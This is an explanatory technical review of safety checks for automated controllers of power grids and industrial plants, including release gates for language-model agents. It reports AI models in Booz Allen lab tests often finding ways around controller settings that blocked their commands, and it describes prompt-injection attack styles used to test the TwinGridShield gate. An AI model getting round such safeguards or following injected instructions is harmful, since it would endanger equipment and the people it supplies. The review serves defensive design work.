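As in the earlier example, three parallel lines, each rated at 100 MW, carry a total of 180 MW. A controller opens one of them, perhaps to redirect power elsewhere. Half an hour later, demand has risen, but the controller still can't close the line because of a cool-down period.

| Moment | Total flow | Lines in service | Flow on each | One-step check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
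| Before the command | 180 MW | 3 | 60 MW | |
| After one line opens | 180 MW | 2 | 90 MW | Pass |
| After demand rises | 210 MW | 2 | 105 MW | No command to check |

The rise in demand overloads both remaining lines, putting 105 MW on each, and switching them can't help because opening one would put all 210 MW on the other. Under Grid2Op's default rules, both would trip after being overloaded for more than two steps, and the customers they supply would lose power. With the third line in service, each line would have carried 70 MW.

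The check made no error about the command it examined, since 90 MW was the right prediction and lay within the limit. What it needed to ask was whether the grid could still be kept safe afterwards. Control theory expresses this with a control-invariant set, a set of safe states from which some available action always keeps the system inside the set. If $W$ contains every disturbance that the author wants to allow for, such as a rise in demand, then $C\subseteq S$ is control-invariant when

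$$\text{for every } x\in C \text{ there is an } a \text{ such that } f(x,a,w)\in C \text{ for every } w\in W .$$

Doing nothing counts as an action. The winning states of the water tank are the same idea for a system with a finite list of states. The improved release rule replaces $S$ with $C$:

$$\text{release } a \text{ only if } f(x,a,w)\in C \text{ for every } w\in W .$$

From any state in $C$, the check can always supply a safe action. Malik's one-step shield does not guarantee this, so it can fail to find a substitute.

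The state has to include the time left on each cool-down. If two grids have identical flows but the third line can return in five minutes in one and two hours in the other, only one of them may belong to $C$. The shield's designer also has to decide which actions count. If the operator may disconnect 10 MW of demand, the grid at 210 MW is no longer a dead end, although those customers lose power.

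For parallel lines the set is easy to describe. With $n$ equal lines in service, each rated at $R$, opening one is acceptable if

$$\text{highest demand before the cool-down ends}\le (n-1)R .$$

In the example, the limit is 200 MW, so a forecast of 210 MW would have blocked the command. A check that applied the N-1 rule to the predicted state would also have blocked it, whether the cool-down lasted five minutes or a day. Such a check would therefore refuse many openings that the operator could safely reverse.

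### The cost of looking further ahead

On a meshed grid no simple formula describes the set, and the direct alternative is to simulate sequences of actions. Their number multiplies with every step:

| Actions considered at each step | Two-step sequences | Three-step sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 209 | 43,681 | 9 million |
| 512 | 262,144 | 134 million |
| 66,978 | 4.5 billion | 300 trillion |

If each simulation took a millisecond, testing all two-step sequences from a list of 512 actions would take about four and a half minutes, just within a five-minute decision interval. Testing all three-step sequences would take 37 hours. These times assume that the future is known. Testing each sequence against ten possible demand patterns would take ten times as long.

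A check needs to find only one safe continuation, not examine them all. Before releasing a command, it could simulate a fixed plan, such as "do nothing, then reclose the line when the cool-down ends", against the highest demand in the forecast. A twelve-step cool-down would take about a dozen simulations. If the plan keeps every line within its limit, the command does not lead to a dead end during the cool-down. This method would reject some commands that a full search would allow, because a better plan may exist when the fixed one fails.

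The details of the simulation matter as much as its length. Grid2Op offers several ways to look ahead. Its *Simulator* lets a program chain predictions, but it ignores cool-downs and does not disconnect overloaded lines. In the three-line example, it would reclose the third line as soon as demand rose and show no problem. Grid2Op's *Model Based / Planning methods* also lists a forecast environment, which runs on predicted conditions.

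Checking several steps ahead would also reduce false blocks. Marot and colleagues thought that planning sequences of actions was one of the two things that most distinguished the best agents of 2020. Most interventions were a single substation change, but one leading agent made up to 15 changes in a row. A one-step check evaluates each change alone, so it could block the first move of a sequence that briefly increases the load on a line before reducing it. Malik lists multi-step prediction as future work, particularly for overloads that take time to spread.

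### Several controllers on one grid

The competitions give one agent control of the whole network, but real grids have many decision-makers. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, examines what happens as more of these decision-makers use AI.

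The model is a game between companies that generate power and companies that buy it for groups of customers. One randomly chosen player at a time may change how much it produces or consumes. The player weights its options by payoff, using the same exponential formula as the Gibbs prior, so it usually picks a good option and occasionally a poor one. Overall welfare is measured as the sum of the payoffs minus a heavy penalty for any mismatch between supply and demand.

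Tapia and colleagues represented AI as four separate advantages: a wider choice of options, more frequent decisions, more reliable communications and a stronger tendency to pick the best option. They tested each advantage separately, giving it to between one and twelve players of each type, and ran every setting 50 times for 1,000 rounds. When a few players had the wider choice of options, the overall result improved, but as their number grew, more runs fell into a much worse outcome and stayed there. The other three advantages did no comparable harm.

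The cause was the size of the mistakes. An ordinary player could change its output only slightly, so the next players could easily correct a poor choice. A player with the full range of options could make a very large change by chance. The others often could not restore the balance before someone made another mistake, because only one player moved at a time, each within its own limits. When the researchers restricted every player to small changes, the runs settled at a stable level.

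This is thin evidence about real grids. Nothing in the model learns, and "AI" means only that a player has more options to choose from. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on, and their version reached the bad outcome even before they divided the players into those with AI and those without. The model has no individual lines to overload and no cascades. The paper had not been through formal peer review, and Tapia and colleagues call their findings suggestive. RAND later told a wider audience that the researchers had simulated "a working power grid" and that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves. In the model, those operators ran out of room to compensate but had no difficulty understanding the moves.

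The mechanism still matters for consequence checks, because several checks can approve commands that are harmful only in combination. Suppose line A carries 110 MW and line B carries 70 MW, and both are rated at 100 MW. Two controllers, each with its own check, detect the overload simultaneously and propose to shift 20 MW each from A to B. Each check predicts 90 MW on both lines and releases the command. Together the two commands leave 70 MW on A and 110 MW on B. At the next step both controllers detect an overload on B and shift the power back, again with the approval of both checks. This happens even though neither check's model of the grid is faulty, because neither check has access to the other controller's command.

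A shared check that takes commands one at a time and updates its model after each would prevent this, but the grid's owners would have to agree on who runs it, and every controller would depend on it. The largest grid that Dogoulis and Cordy used comes close to this arrangement. Its rules allow one action in each of three areas at the same step, but a single agent chooses all three and can simulate them together.

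Another remedy is to divide the spare capacity in advance. Line B has room for 30 MW, so each controller might receive a budget of 15 MW. If both act, A drops to 80 MW and B rises to exactly 100. If only one acts, A still drops to 95. The controllers don't need to communicate during operation, and the budgets limit the effect of a single mistake, as the limit on step size does in RAND's model. They can also waste capacity. If A had started at 120 MW and only one controller had noticed, shifting its 15 MW would have left A overloaded while half of B's spare capacity went unused.

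## Release gates for language-model agents that operate the grid

A reinforcement-learning controller chooses from a fixed list of actions, so its designers know in advance everything it can propose. A language-model agent writes text that other software must turn into a command. Most grid agents published since 2025 run on a simulated network, where a wrong command does no physical harm. Before anyone connects such an agent to real breakers, it needs a release gate, a consequence check that every command must pass to reach the equipment.

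### From a request to a tool call

*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes an agent from Argonne National Laboratory that answers questions about standard test grids. When a user asks it to raise the load at bus 10 to 50 MW, for example, the language model interprets the request, looks up the state of the stored grid and calls a tool for changing loads with the bus number and new value. Ordinary software checks the fields, changes the stored grid and runs an optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest generator outputs within the grid's limits. The language model then puts the result into words.

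Leaving the arithmetic to a solver makes sense, because language models do it badly. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on calculating line flows directly from the grid data. GPT-5.5 was wrong by an average of 3 MW per line on a 14-bus grid and 99 MW on a 118-bus grid. When it could call a solver, its average error stayed below 0.003 MW. Newer models may do better, but on this evidence nobody should rely on a language model's own assessment of whether its command is safe.

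Agents with the same solver can still report different results. Jin and colleagues gave six language models the same solver and had them look for the most critical lines on the 118-bus grid. Five named the same lines and reported a worst overload of 137%, while GPT-5 Mini named a slightly different set and reported 165%. The models must have run different calculations or reported the results differently. A release gate should therefore specify which calculation to run rather than leave that choice to the agent.

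GridMind also checks that the solver converged and that power in and power out balance to within 0.0001 per unit, which is 0.01 MW on the usual 100 MVA base. In an example in the paper's appendix, however, the agent reported a converged solution with 4,242 MW of load and only 3,868 MW of generation. Generation has to cover the load plus losses, so one of these figures must be wrong. The agent mentioned the 374 MW gap and suggested a reporting error. That may be right, since the log counts 53 generators where the paper lists 54, and the total may have left one out. But the software gave the solution a quality score of 7.2 out of 10 and continued. An engineer reading the answer can investigate the gap, but a release gate needs a rule that blocks the command until someone has done so.

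GridMind's tools change only its stored network. Rojas and colleagues distinguish read tools, which fetch or compute information, from write tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a schedule or a control setting. They recommend requiring simulation, rule checks or human approval before a write tool runs.

### Rollback in Grid-Agent's sandbox

In *Grid-Agent*, Zhang, Saber and colleagues (2025) built an agent that plans actions to fix a network with overloaded lines, bad voltages or buses cut off from supply. Its instructions are to try switching first, then batteries, and to disconnect customers only as a last resort. The planner must answer only with a list of tool calls in JSON, a standard text format for structured data.

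The agent works in a sandbox, a separate copy of the network model. Before each action, a pre-check confirms that the call is well formed and that the power-flow solver can still find a solution. After the plan runs, a validator runs another power flow and checks that the original violations are gone and no new ones have appeared. If the plan made things worse, or no better, the software restores the copy to its earlier state and prompts the agent for another plan. The paper does not define when one set of violations is worse than another, and its printed algorithm omits the restore step.

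Zhang and colleagues tested six language models on seven scenarios, with up to 29 violations at once. Four models resolved every scenario. The two smallest, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 nano, succeeded in 63% and 44% of cases. The fastest model took under six seconds on average, and the two largest took more than 16 seconds. GPT-4.1 nano hardly ever disconnected customers, though doing so may have been the only remedy in some scenarios.

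These figures measure how well the models plan. A failure means that violations remained in the sandbox, so the success rates do not measure how often the validator would pass a harmful plan. The paper reports no separate test of this. Zhang and colleagues also leave a comparison with a conventional optimiser to future work. The agent often proposes placing a battery at a bus, which a control room cannot normally do in seconds.

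Rollback is reliable in the sandbox because the software has kept a copy of the old state and can simply load it. On a real grid, undoing a command $a$ takes another command $a'$ that brings the system back to where it was:

$$f(f(x,a),a')=x .$$

If $x$ records only which breakers are open, such a command usually exists, because someone can close the breaker again. But the physical state also includes the temperature of the lines and the wear on generator shafts. Closing a breaker does not cool a line at once, and no command removes metal fatigue or mends the coupling that broke in the Aurora test. The Illinois design, which recloses a breaker after a harmful opening, is a rollback on live equipment, so it also cannot immediately cool a line or repair physical damage.

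Grid-Agent's rollback would still be useful on a real grid, as part of a consequence check, if the software discarded failed attempts and sent out only the final, validated plan. However, the software runs a power flow after each action only to see whether it can stop early, and the validator checks only the state at the end. A plan of three switching operations could overload a line at the second and relieve it at the third. No time passes between operations in the sandbox, but on a real grid a relay might trip the line before the third. A gate therefore has to check the state after every step, in the order in which the equipment will carry out the steps.

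### How many agents have an explicit gate

Rojas and colleagues compared eight earlier language-model systems for power grids and found no explicit gate in any of them. By their count, four relied on the solver's answer without a separate check, and two, including Grid-Agent, had some validation but no rule for what to do when it failed. Of the remaining two, one had no check and the other was only a roadmap.

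Rafy, who proposed the gate TwinGridShield, made a similar list of five systems. Three of them also appear in the tutorial, so the two lists cover ten different systems, and neither list records an explicit gate for any of them. Both lists are selections made by researchers who were presenting a gate of their own. Rafy also describes Grid-Agent's safeguard as a language-model sandbox, although it runs a real power-flow solver, and lists GridMind as executing actions, although its tools only edit a model.

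Rojas and colleagues propose a gate that, unlike a release gate, controls whether the agent may report a number. The agent may do so only if a trusted tool computed the number and the result passed its checks. When a check fails, the agent has to say so instead of giving a figure. They used this approach in a repair agent that simulates each action and looks at the result before choosing the next. It fully repaired 17 of 39 faulty networks and cut total violations from 497 to 237. A language model that had to propose a repair without simulating it fixed three networks and left 475 violations. The agent's success rate fell from 62% on the 14-bus grid to 23% on the 57-bus grid, partly because it ran out of steps. The researchers counted violations by rerunning the solver on each final network, so falsely claiming a repair could not improve an agent's results.

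### TwinGridShield's two stages

In Rafy's design the agent has no credentials for the equipment. It can propose four commands: set a generator's output, open a line, disconnect a fraction of the load at a bus, or do nothing. The first stage rejects any other command, as well as any that refers to nonexistent equipment or gives a number outside the permitted range.

The agent's vocabulary contains no command to close a line. This rules out the out-of-phase closing that wrecked the Aurora generator, but it also means that a person has to restore every line the agent opens.

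In the second stage, the gate applies the command to a read-only snapshot of the grid and solves a DC power flow. One generator, called the slack, makes up any difference between supply and demand. If the agent lowers another generator's output by 20 MW, the slack's output rises by the same amount, and the gate checks that the slack stays within its limit. On a real grid, several generators would share the change, so the actual flows would differ somewhat from the predicted ones.

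The gate then releases a command only if the predicted state stays within the limits of the safe set, including the budget for disconnected load. If it refuses the command, it does nothing and refers the decision elsewhere. The gate also tests "do nothing" against these limits. If a line is already overloaded, doing nothing fails the test too, but it remains the fallback. The gate also refuses a command that would reduce the overload without removing it, as happens under the Illinois rule.

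The gate logs every decision. Each log entry $r_t$ contains the command, the verdict, the reason and a fingerprint of the grid's state, and the software computes a new fingerprint from it and the previous one:

$$h_t=H(h_{t-1},r_t).$$

$H$ is a hash function, which turns any record into a short code that changes if the record changes. If someone later changes a refusal to an approval, every code after that entry stops matching. Rafy made such a change and the software detected it. Someone who can rewrite the whole chain could still hide a change, so an investigator needs a recent code stored somewhere else. The log helps people work out afterwards what happened but does not affect what the gate releases.

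### When an assumption fails

Rafy guarantees that no released command takes the modelled grid outside the safe set. This guarantee rests on three assumptions, and the earlier example of two parallel lines shows what each contributes. Each line is rated at 100 MW and carries 40 MW, and the agent asks to open line 1. The gate predicts that line 2 will then carry 80 MW, which is within its rating, and releases the command.

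| Assumption | How it could be false | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every command passes through the gate | A technician opens line 2 at the substation | The town loses its supply, and the gate has no record of the second command |
| Equipment carries out only released commands | Faulty software sends the approved command to both breakers | The town loses its supply, although the log shows one harmless approval |
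| The model predicts the result exactly | Line 2 can really carry only 70 MW | Line 2 is overloaded by 14% |

The gate's own calculation cannot detect any of these failures. Separate measures can make the first two less likely, such as removing other routes to the breakers and comparing what each device did with what the gate released. For the third, it is most useful to estimate how much harm an error in the model does.

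### The zero in the main experiment

Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test grid with five generators and 20 lines and transformers. He ran 1,000 trials, each with slightly different loads. Half represented ordinary use, and half represented a prompt injection attack, in which someone hides instructions in a document or message that the agent reads.

No language model took part. A random program stood in for it and chose an unsafe command with a probability of 84% in the attacked trials and 6% in the ordinary ones. It drew the unsafe commands from the eight most severe that were available in each trial. Rafy then gave the same proposals to four arrangements:

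| Check before release | Unsafe commands released in 500 attacked trials | Unsafe commands released in 500 ordinary trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 421 | 40 |
| Schema validation | 421 | 40 |
| Text filter | 210 | 40 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 | 0 |

The last column follows from the overall percentages in the paper. None of the arrangements blocked a safe command.

The first three rows mostly reflect the experiment's design. Schema validation stopped nothing because every proposal was deliberately well formed. The text filter looked for visible signs of injection and recognised two of the four attack styles (openly worded instructions and role-play). It missed the other two (disguised instructions and tampered procedures), so about half of the 421 unsafe commands got through. A better filter would have stopped more. The random program set the 84%, so that figure doesn't measure how easily an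 attacker could mislead a real agent.

The 40 unsafe commands in the ordinary trials, which represent honest mistakes, show the difference between the two methods more clearly. No suspicious text prompted these commands, so the text filter released all of them, and a better text filter would have done the same. A consequence check examines a command's effect, regardless of why the agent proposed it.

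A text filter can in turn stop actions that a consequence check lets through because they break no physical limit. For example, an agent might leak confidential data, or disconnect customers for no good reason while staying within the load-shedding budget. Rafy accepts that his gate cannot check whether the aim behind a command is legitimate, and he regards the two methods as complementary.

The zero in the bottom row comes with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.76%. When no failures occur in $n$ trials, the upper end of this kind of interval is

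$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}=\frac{1.96^2}{500+1.96^2}\approx0.76\%.$$

The interval accounts for chance in the choice of trials, but chance had little to do with the result, because Rafy decided which commands were unsafe using the same power flow, grid state, line ratings and limits that the gate used. The gate could release an unsafe command only if this calculation rejected the command during labelling and then accepted it at the gate. Unless the code contains a bug, that cannot happen, however many trials are run.

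The experiment is still useful as a software test, because it would have exposed a gate that didn't check for islands or that read a limit in the wrong units. Rafy claims only that it shows the code follows its own rule, and he presents the tests with a faulty model as the main evidence.

### Wrong loads and wrong ratings

For those tests, the gate kept its original model while a second calculation with altered values decided what was really safe. In one series, Rafy changed the load at each bus by a random amount, up or down. In the other, he lowered all the true line ratings by the same percentage. The table gives the share of unsafe commands that the gate accepted:

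| Size of the error | Random errors in load | True ratings lower than modelled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

The load errors do less damage because they partly cancel. Suppose a line carries 100 MW to ten customers who take 10 MW each, and each true load differs from the measured one by a random amount of up to 20%. The typical error in the total is

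$$10\times\frac{0.2}{\sqrt3}\times\sqrt{10}\approx3.7\ \text{MW},$$

and half the time it makes the true flow smaller than predicted. If the line's rating is 20% too high, the error is 20 MW every time and always in the dangerous direction. The gate then releases every command that loads the line to between 80% and 100% of its supposed rating.

The cancelling depends on the errors being independent. A snapshot taken before the evening rise in demand may understate all ten loads at once. If each is really 20% higher, the line carries 120 MW and nothing cancels. Rafy did not test errors of this kind, so 5.63% is probably too low for a gate that works from old measurements.

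Both series also leave out some of the worst cases. Rafy excluded trials in which the true grid was already outside its limits before the command, which removed 46 trials with 20% load errors and 159 with 20% rating errors. He gave each line at least 35% more capacity than it needed in the base case. With ratings 20% lower, the lines with the least spare capacity have a margin of only 8% ($1.35\times0.8=1.08$), and loads in the experiment could rise by about that much. Excluding these trials is fair for measuring bad decisions about commands, but a utility with wrong ratings would still have to operate the grid in those states, and its gate would detect no violation.

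### What a safety margin would cost

The obvious remedy is to make the gate stricter than the ratings in its model. If the ratings might be 20% too high, it could treat a 100 MW line as an 80 MW line:

| Predicted flow | No margin | 20% margin | If the line can carry 100 MW | If it can carry only 80 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 MW | Release | Release | Safe | Safe |
| 90 MW | Release | Refuse | Safe | Overloaded |
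| 105 MW | Refuse | Refuse | Overloaded | Overloaded |

The middle row shows the trade-off. Without a margin, the gate makes an unsafe release if the true rating is 80 MW, but adding the margin causes a false block if the true rating is 100 MW. The margin protects against rating errors of up to 20%, but it also makes a fifth of the capacity unavailable on every line whose rating was right.

Rafy mentions this drawback but did not measure it. His tests found no false blocks at any level of error, but the series with lowered ratings could not have produced any, because a command that overloads a line at its modelled rating also overloads it if the actual rating is lower. He did not test modelled ratings that were too low, and adding a margin has the same effect as lowering them.

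As with the Illinois check, the false blocks would happen mostly when lines run close to their limits. Suppose a line carries 110 MW and an operator's command to change generation would bring it down to 90 MW. A gate with the margin would refuse the command and leave the line overloaded.

A utility could use a small margin for lines it has recently surveyed and a larger one where its records are old, which would be less crude than a single margin for the whole grid. The cautious rule in Or's review has a similar effect. It tests the command against every state the grid might plausibly be in, so refusals concentrate where the data are poor. Checking the ratings themselves costs money but does not reduce capacity.

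Rafy's model leaves out AC voltage and reactive power, dynamic behaviour, cascading failures, out-of-date topology and sequences of commands, and no margin on line ratings would make up for these omissions. In the Singapore simulations, the loss of a generator caused the frequency to fall to a dangerous level while every line stayed well within its limit, and TwinGridShield would not have detected the drop. If the stored topology includes a line that is out of service, the gate calculates flows as if that line could carry power. Each trial also ended after one command, so the experiment did not test whether an agent could shed load in small steps that each fit the budget but together exceed it.

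### Approvals that go stale

Even a correct verdict applies only to one command in one state of the grid, and the equipment acts some time later. The delay can be long when an agent issues the command, because a person may have to approve it first.

In the example of the two parallel lines, each line carries 40 MW at night. The gate accepts an order to open one of them, and the order waits for a supervisor. By the time the supervisor approves it, each line carries 60 MW, so opening one puts 120 MW on the other, which is rated at 100 MW. The supervisor could see the gate's calculation, which was correct when it ran.

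*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules for this interval that apply to any AI agent whose actions have outside consequences, from bank transfers to physical devices. According to the paper, an approval can lose its basis when evidence expires, the state of the system changes, someone replaces the policy, or the agent alters the action after the approval. The approval may also have covered an earlier version of the action from the start. For example, an operator might approve a request to disconnect 5% of the load at a bus, after which the agent revises its plan and sends a command to disconnect 50% under the same request number.

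Their remedy is to separate the decision from the authority to act. The check examines one final command with every value filled in. If it passes, the software can issue a grant that covers that exact command and works once. When the agent tries to use the grant, the software checks it again. For a grid, with a command $a$ approved at time $t_0$ and a grant that lasts for a time $T$, the rule could be

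$$\text{execute } a' \text{ at time } t \text{ only if } a'=a,\quad t\le t_0+T \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_t,a)\in S .$$

The first condition stops the altered load-shedding order, and the third stops the delayed opening of the line. The time limit keeps forgotten approvals from being used days later.

Single use matters because some commands do more harm if they are carried out twice. If "disconnect 20%" refers to the load at that moment, carrying it out twice removes 36% of the original load. This can easily happen on a slow network, when software gets no reply and sends the command again.

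Wu and colleagues also count a required piece of evidence only if the software classes it as valid, so evidence that is unknown, missing, expired or contradictory never supports a release. Local rules may add requirements to the basic policy but not remove any. For example, a control room could lower a line's rating on a hot day but not switch off the check for islands. Similarly, Or counts an approval on insufficient evidence as a failure even if the action turns out to be harmless.

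They tested their software on financial transfers, not on a grid. It gave the specified answer in 34 fixed cases and passed 15 further checks, some of which altered an action or followed a grant through its life. In each of 100 trials, 32 processes tried to use the same grant simultaneously, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, one process tried to cancel a grant while another tried to use it, and the grant always ended in a valid state. These results are good evidence that grant tracking works in a small program that keeps its grants in memory. The tests did not cover a control centre where several computers hold copies of the grant and the links between them can fail.

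A second check is useful only if it uses newer measurements. TwinGridShield takes less than a millisecond on its small grid, so it could run again just before the command leaves. But if the control centre updates its estimate of the grid every few minutes, the second run may use the same snapshot as the first and would then give the same answer. The gate should therefore also check the age of the data, and refuse the command or request new readings when the data are too old. GridMind reuses a stored result only if its log contains no later changes to the network. That log records users' edits to the model, so it would not register a rise in demand on a real grid.

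Two valid grants can also conflict, like the two commands in the earlier example with three lines. Rechecking each grant at the moment of use solves this only if the software handles one grant at a time and updates its model after each command.

The grant also depends on much the same conditions as Rafy's guarantee. Wu and colleagues do not claim that the evidence is true, that every command passes through their check, or that the equipment responds as commanded. Even if an operator used a grant within a second of a perfect check, a sticking breaker like the one at Pleasant Prairie could still take three seconds to close.

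## Valve and pump commands in process plants

In May 2026 the cold rooms at an Israeli food plant began to warm up because an intruder had reprogrammed the refrigeration controllers. The intrusion also destroyed three compressors. The refrigeration engineers who came to make repairs expected a mechanical fault. According to Cooling Post's *Cyber attacker targets refrigeration plant*, they found wrong setpoints and safety limits, motorised valves in manual mode and held open, and a central controller that no longer accepted their login.

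The security company Profero handled the response and blamed Cyber Isnaad Front, which it describes as a front for the Iranian state. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *APT and financial attacks on industrial organizations in Q2 2026* (2026) summarises Profero's findings. With the valves open, the carbon dioxide refrigerant circulated freely, and liquid entered the compressors and wrecked them. Some carbon dioxide escaped into the air. The replacement compressors were a different type, so the engineers had to rework much of the system and refill it, which took most of a week.

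The published accounts differ on whether this was one incident or two. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* treats the erased controller configuration and the wrecked compressors as separate cases. Cooling Post places both at one plant with an older and a newer refrigeration system. The intruder changed only settings on the older system, and the engineers restored it the same night. On the newer system, the intruder also erased the record of which sensor or machine was connected to each terminal, so the engineers had to trace every wire. Cooling Post's version is more detailed and fits Kaspersky's summary, but all three accounts rest on Profero's report and so do not independently confirm one another.

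### What would have protected the compressors

ACHR News' *6 essential steps for teaching CO2 refrigeration* describes a simple carbon dioxide system in which compressors push hot gas into a gas cooler. A valve then lowers the pressure, and the refrigerant turns to liquid and collects in a tank. From there it flows to the cold rooms, where it absorbs heat and evaporates, and the gas returns to the compressors. Compressors are built for gas, and because liquid hardly compresses, enough of it can break their moving parts.

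The most useful interlock would have been a liquid sensor ahead of the compressors, wired directly to their stop circuit. It would have prevented the compressors from running on liquid, though it would not have kept the liquid out of the pipes. The direct wiring matters because an interlock that relied on the plant's controller could have failed along with it. The intruder rewrote the safety limits, which were values in the controller, and erased the controller's fault inputs, the connections through which other devices report trouble.

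Relief valves, one form of fixed protection, did open and release carbon dioxide. This keeps pipes and tanks from bursting, but it cannot keep liquid away from a compressor.

Settings on the equipment offer weaker protection than separate wiring. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that in laboratory tests by the consultancy Booz Allen, one controller initially rejected an AI model's command to stop, and in one trial a setting on the equipment kept a motor from starting remotely. The models often found a way around such obstacles.

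A consequence check would have needed to predict where the liquid would go. In a simplified model, let $M$ be the mass of liquid on the low-pressure side, between the valves and the compressors. Then

$$\frac{dM}{dt}=m_{\text{in}}-\frac{Q}{L},$$

where $m_{\text{in}}$ is the liquid that the valves let through each second, $Q$ is the heat that the cold rooms supply and $L$ is the heat needed to evaporate one kilogram, roughly 250 kJ for carbon dioxide at these temperatures. If the cold rooms supply 150 kW, they evaporate 0.6 kg per second, and a valve that passes 0.6 kg per second does no harm. At 100 kW they evaporate only 0.4 kg, and 0.2 kg of liquid builds up every second. The same valve position is therefore safe when the plant is busy and dangerous when it is quiet.

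The check would also have had to account for how long the valve would stay open. In automatic mode the controller closes the valve again as conditions change, but in manual mode it stays where it is until someone moves it. A one-step check of pressures and temperatures a second after the command would probably have detected no problem. A check has to treat switching a valve to manual as a separate command, with effects that last until someone reverses it.

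Such a check could not have used measurements from the controller that the intruder had reconfigured, because those readings were no longer reliable. Food & Drink Business reports that the security firm Claroty found similar flaws in two widely used refrigeration controllers, which would have let an intruder manipulate the cooling while the system kept reporting normal temperatures. Both manufacturers have since fixed the flaws.

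A check covers only the damage mechanisms written into it. An engineer who thought only of spoiled food might limit room temperature, and one who thought of burst pipes might add a pressure limit. Neither limit covers damage from liquid entering the compressor. Help Net Security argues that sending a command to a controller is easy and that attackers have mostly lacked the engineering knowledge to turn access into damage. Whoever writes a check needs that same knowledge for every machine the commands can reach.

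### Surges, hot motors and dry pumps

Three textbook mechanisms show what that involves. In each, the harm depends on what has happened over a period.

When a valve closes on a water pipe, the moving water behind it has to stop, and the pressure rises. For a fast closure the rise is

$$\Delta p=\rho\,c\,\Delta v,$$

where $\rho$ is the density of water, $\Delta v$ is the change in its speed and $c$ is the speed of a pressure wave in the pipe, roughly 1,000 metres per second. Stopping water that moves at 2 metres per second adds about 2 megapascals, or 20 times atmospheric pressure. A closure counts as fast if it finishes before the pressure wave has travelled to the far end of the pipe and back. In a slower closure, the returning wave relieves some of the pressure.

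Several small closures can add up in the same way. Suppose a pipe can withstand an extra 1 megapascal, and three commands in quick succession each slow the water by 0.5 metres per second. Each adds 0.5 megapascals and would pass a check alone, but together they add 1.5 megapascals. The check therefore has to track the total change in water speed over the wave's travel time. A valve motor geared to turn slowly is a simpler remedy and works no matter who sends the command. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026) mentions a cyber incident at Køge in Denmark that ended in a ruptured main pipeline, but does not give the cause of the rupture.

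Electric motors accumulate heat. While it starts, a typical pump motor draws several times its normal current, and the heat in its windings rises with the square of the current. The motor then cools slowly. Suppose each start uses up 40% of the temperature rise that the motor can tolerate, and that the excess heat decays with a time constant of 30 minutes, which leaves 72% of it after ten minutes. If an operator starts the motor every ten minutes, the heat builds up as follows (ignoring the heat from normal running):

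| Start | Heat left from earlier starts | Heat after this start |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 40% |
| Second | 29% | 69% |
| Third | 49% | 89% |
| Fourth | 64% | 104% |

The four commands are identical, and only the last one overheats the motor. Many motor relays already keep a running estimate of this heat or limit the number of starts in an hour, so fixed protection also accounts for past starts here. A consequence check can add to this protection by examining the command to stop. If the pump stops just after its third start, it has to cool for about 12 minutes before another start is safe. The check could test whether the plant can do without the pump for that long. If it can't, stopping the pump leads to a dead end like the one in the three-line grid example.

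The liquid passing through a centrifugal pump usually cools and lubricates its seals, so running the pump dry can ruin them. A check on commands therefore needs to track the volume of liquid upstream. If a tank holds 0.9 cubic metres above the pump's intake and the pump draws 1.8 cubic metres an hour, closing the tank's inlet valve leaves the pump dry in half an hour. A check that examined only pump commands would miss this, because the harmful command went to a valve. A switch that stops the pump when the tank level is low would protect it whatever caused the level to drop, and would be worth having in most plants anyway.

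### Checks with a memory

A check can keep history by adding a stored quantity $z$ to the state, such as motor heat, liquid mass or recent change in flow. After each command or time step the check updates it, and the release rule gains a second condition:

$$z_{k+1}=g(z_k,x_k,a_k),\qquad \text{release } a_k \text{ only if } f(x_k,a_k)\in S \text{ and } z_{k+1}\le z_{\max}.$$

For the motor, $g$ reduces the stored heat to allow for cooling and adds 40% if the command is a start.

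Stephen McLaughlin's 2013 paper *Stateful Policy Enforcement for Control System Device Usage* proposes an enforcement layer of this general kind. Its rules limit what operators and embedded controllers may do with a machine, and can account for the machine's mechanical limits and what nearby devices are doing. The paper also considers how to respond to violations. Dropping a command that is legitimate but slightly wrong can itself create an unsafe condition, so the response has to suit the device. A motor can usually stay off for a few more minutes, for example, but a cooling valve may need to open immediately.

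The stored history can be wrong. If the check restarts and sets $z$ to zero, it treats a hot motor as cold. Assuming that the motor is hot whenever the check restarts avoids this but causes some delay. If the check counts commands, it misses a start from the switch beside the motor, which it can detect by measuring the motor's current instead. Someone who replaces the motor also has to reset the record, or the check will apply the old motor's history to the new one.

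### Checking a controller's program

A programmable logic controller runs a short program many times a second to read the sensors, calculate its outputs and set them. A single upload of a new program can therefore determine every later valve and pump command. Those commands do not cross the control network, where they might be checked.

*A Trusted Safety Verifier for Process Controller Code* (McLaughlin, Zonouz, Pohly and McDaniel, 2014) presents a verifier that runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, placed on the line to the controller, where it intercepts every new program. The verifier translates the program into a simpler intermediate language and follows its possible paths with the sensor values left as unknowns, a technique called symbolic execution. It then searches the resulting states, over successive cycles of the program, for one that breaks a safety rule written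 by the plant's engineers. The controller receives the program only if the search finds no violation. Otherwise the operators get an example of how the violation could occur.

Suppose a program opens a tank's inlet when the level is low and opens its drain when the temperature is high, but the engineers' rule forbids opening both together. An ordinary test might never combine a low level with a high temperature, but the verifier finds the combination because it checks every path, including rare ones.

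The verifier checked a test program in under three minutes on average and under six in the worst case. That would be far too slow for a load-shedding command, but engineers seldom change a controller's program and can usually wait a few minutes when they do.

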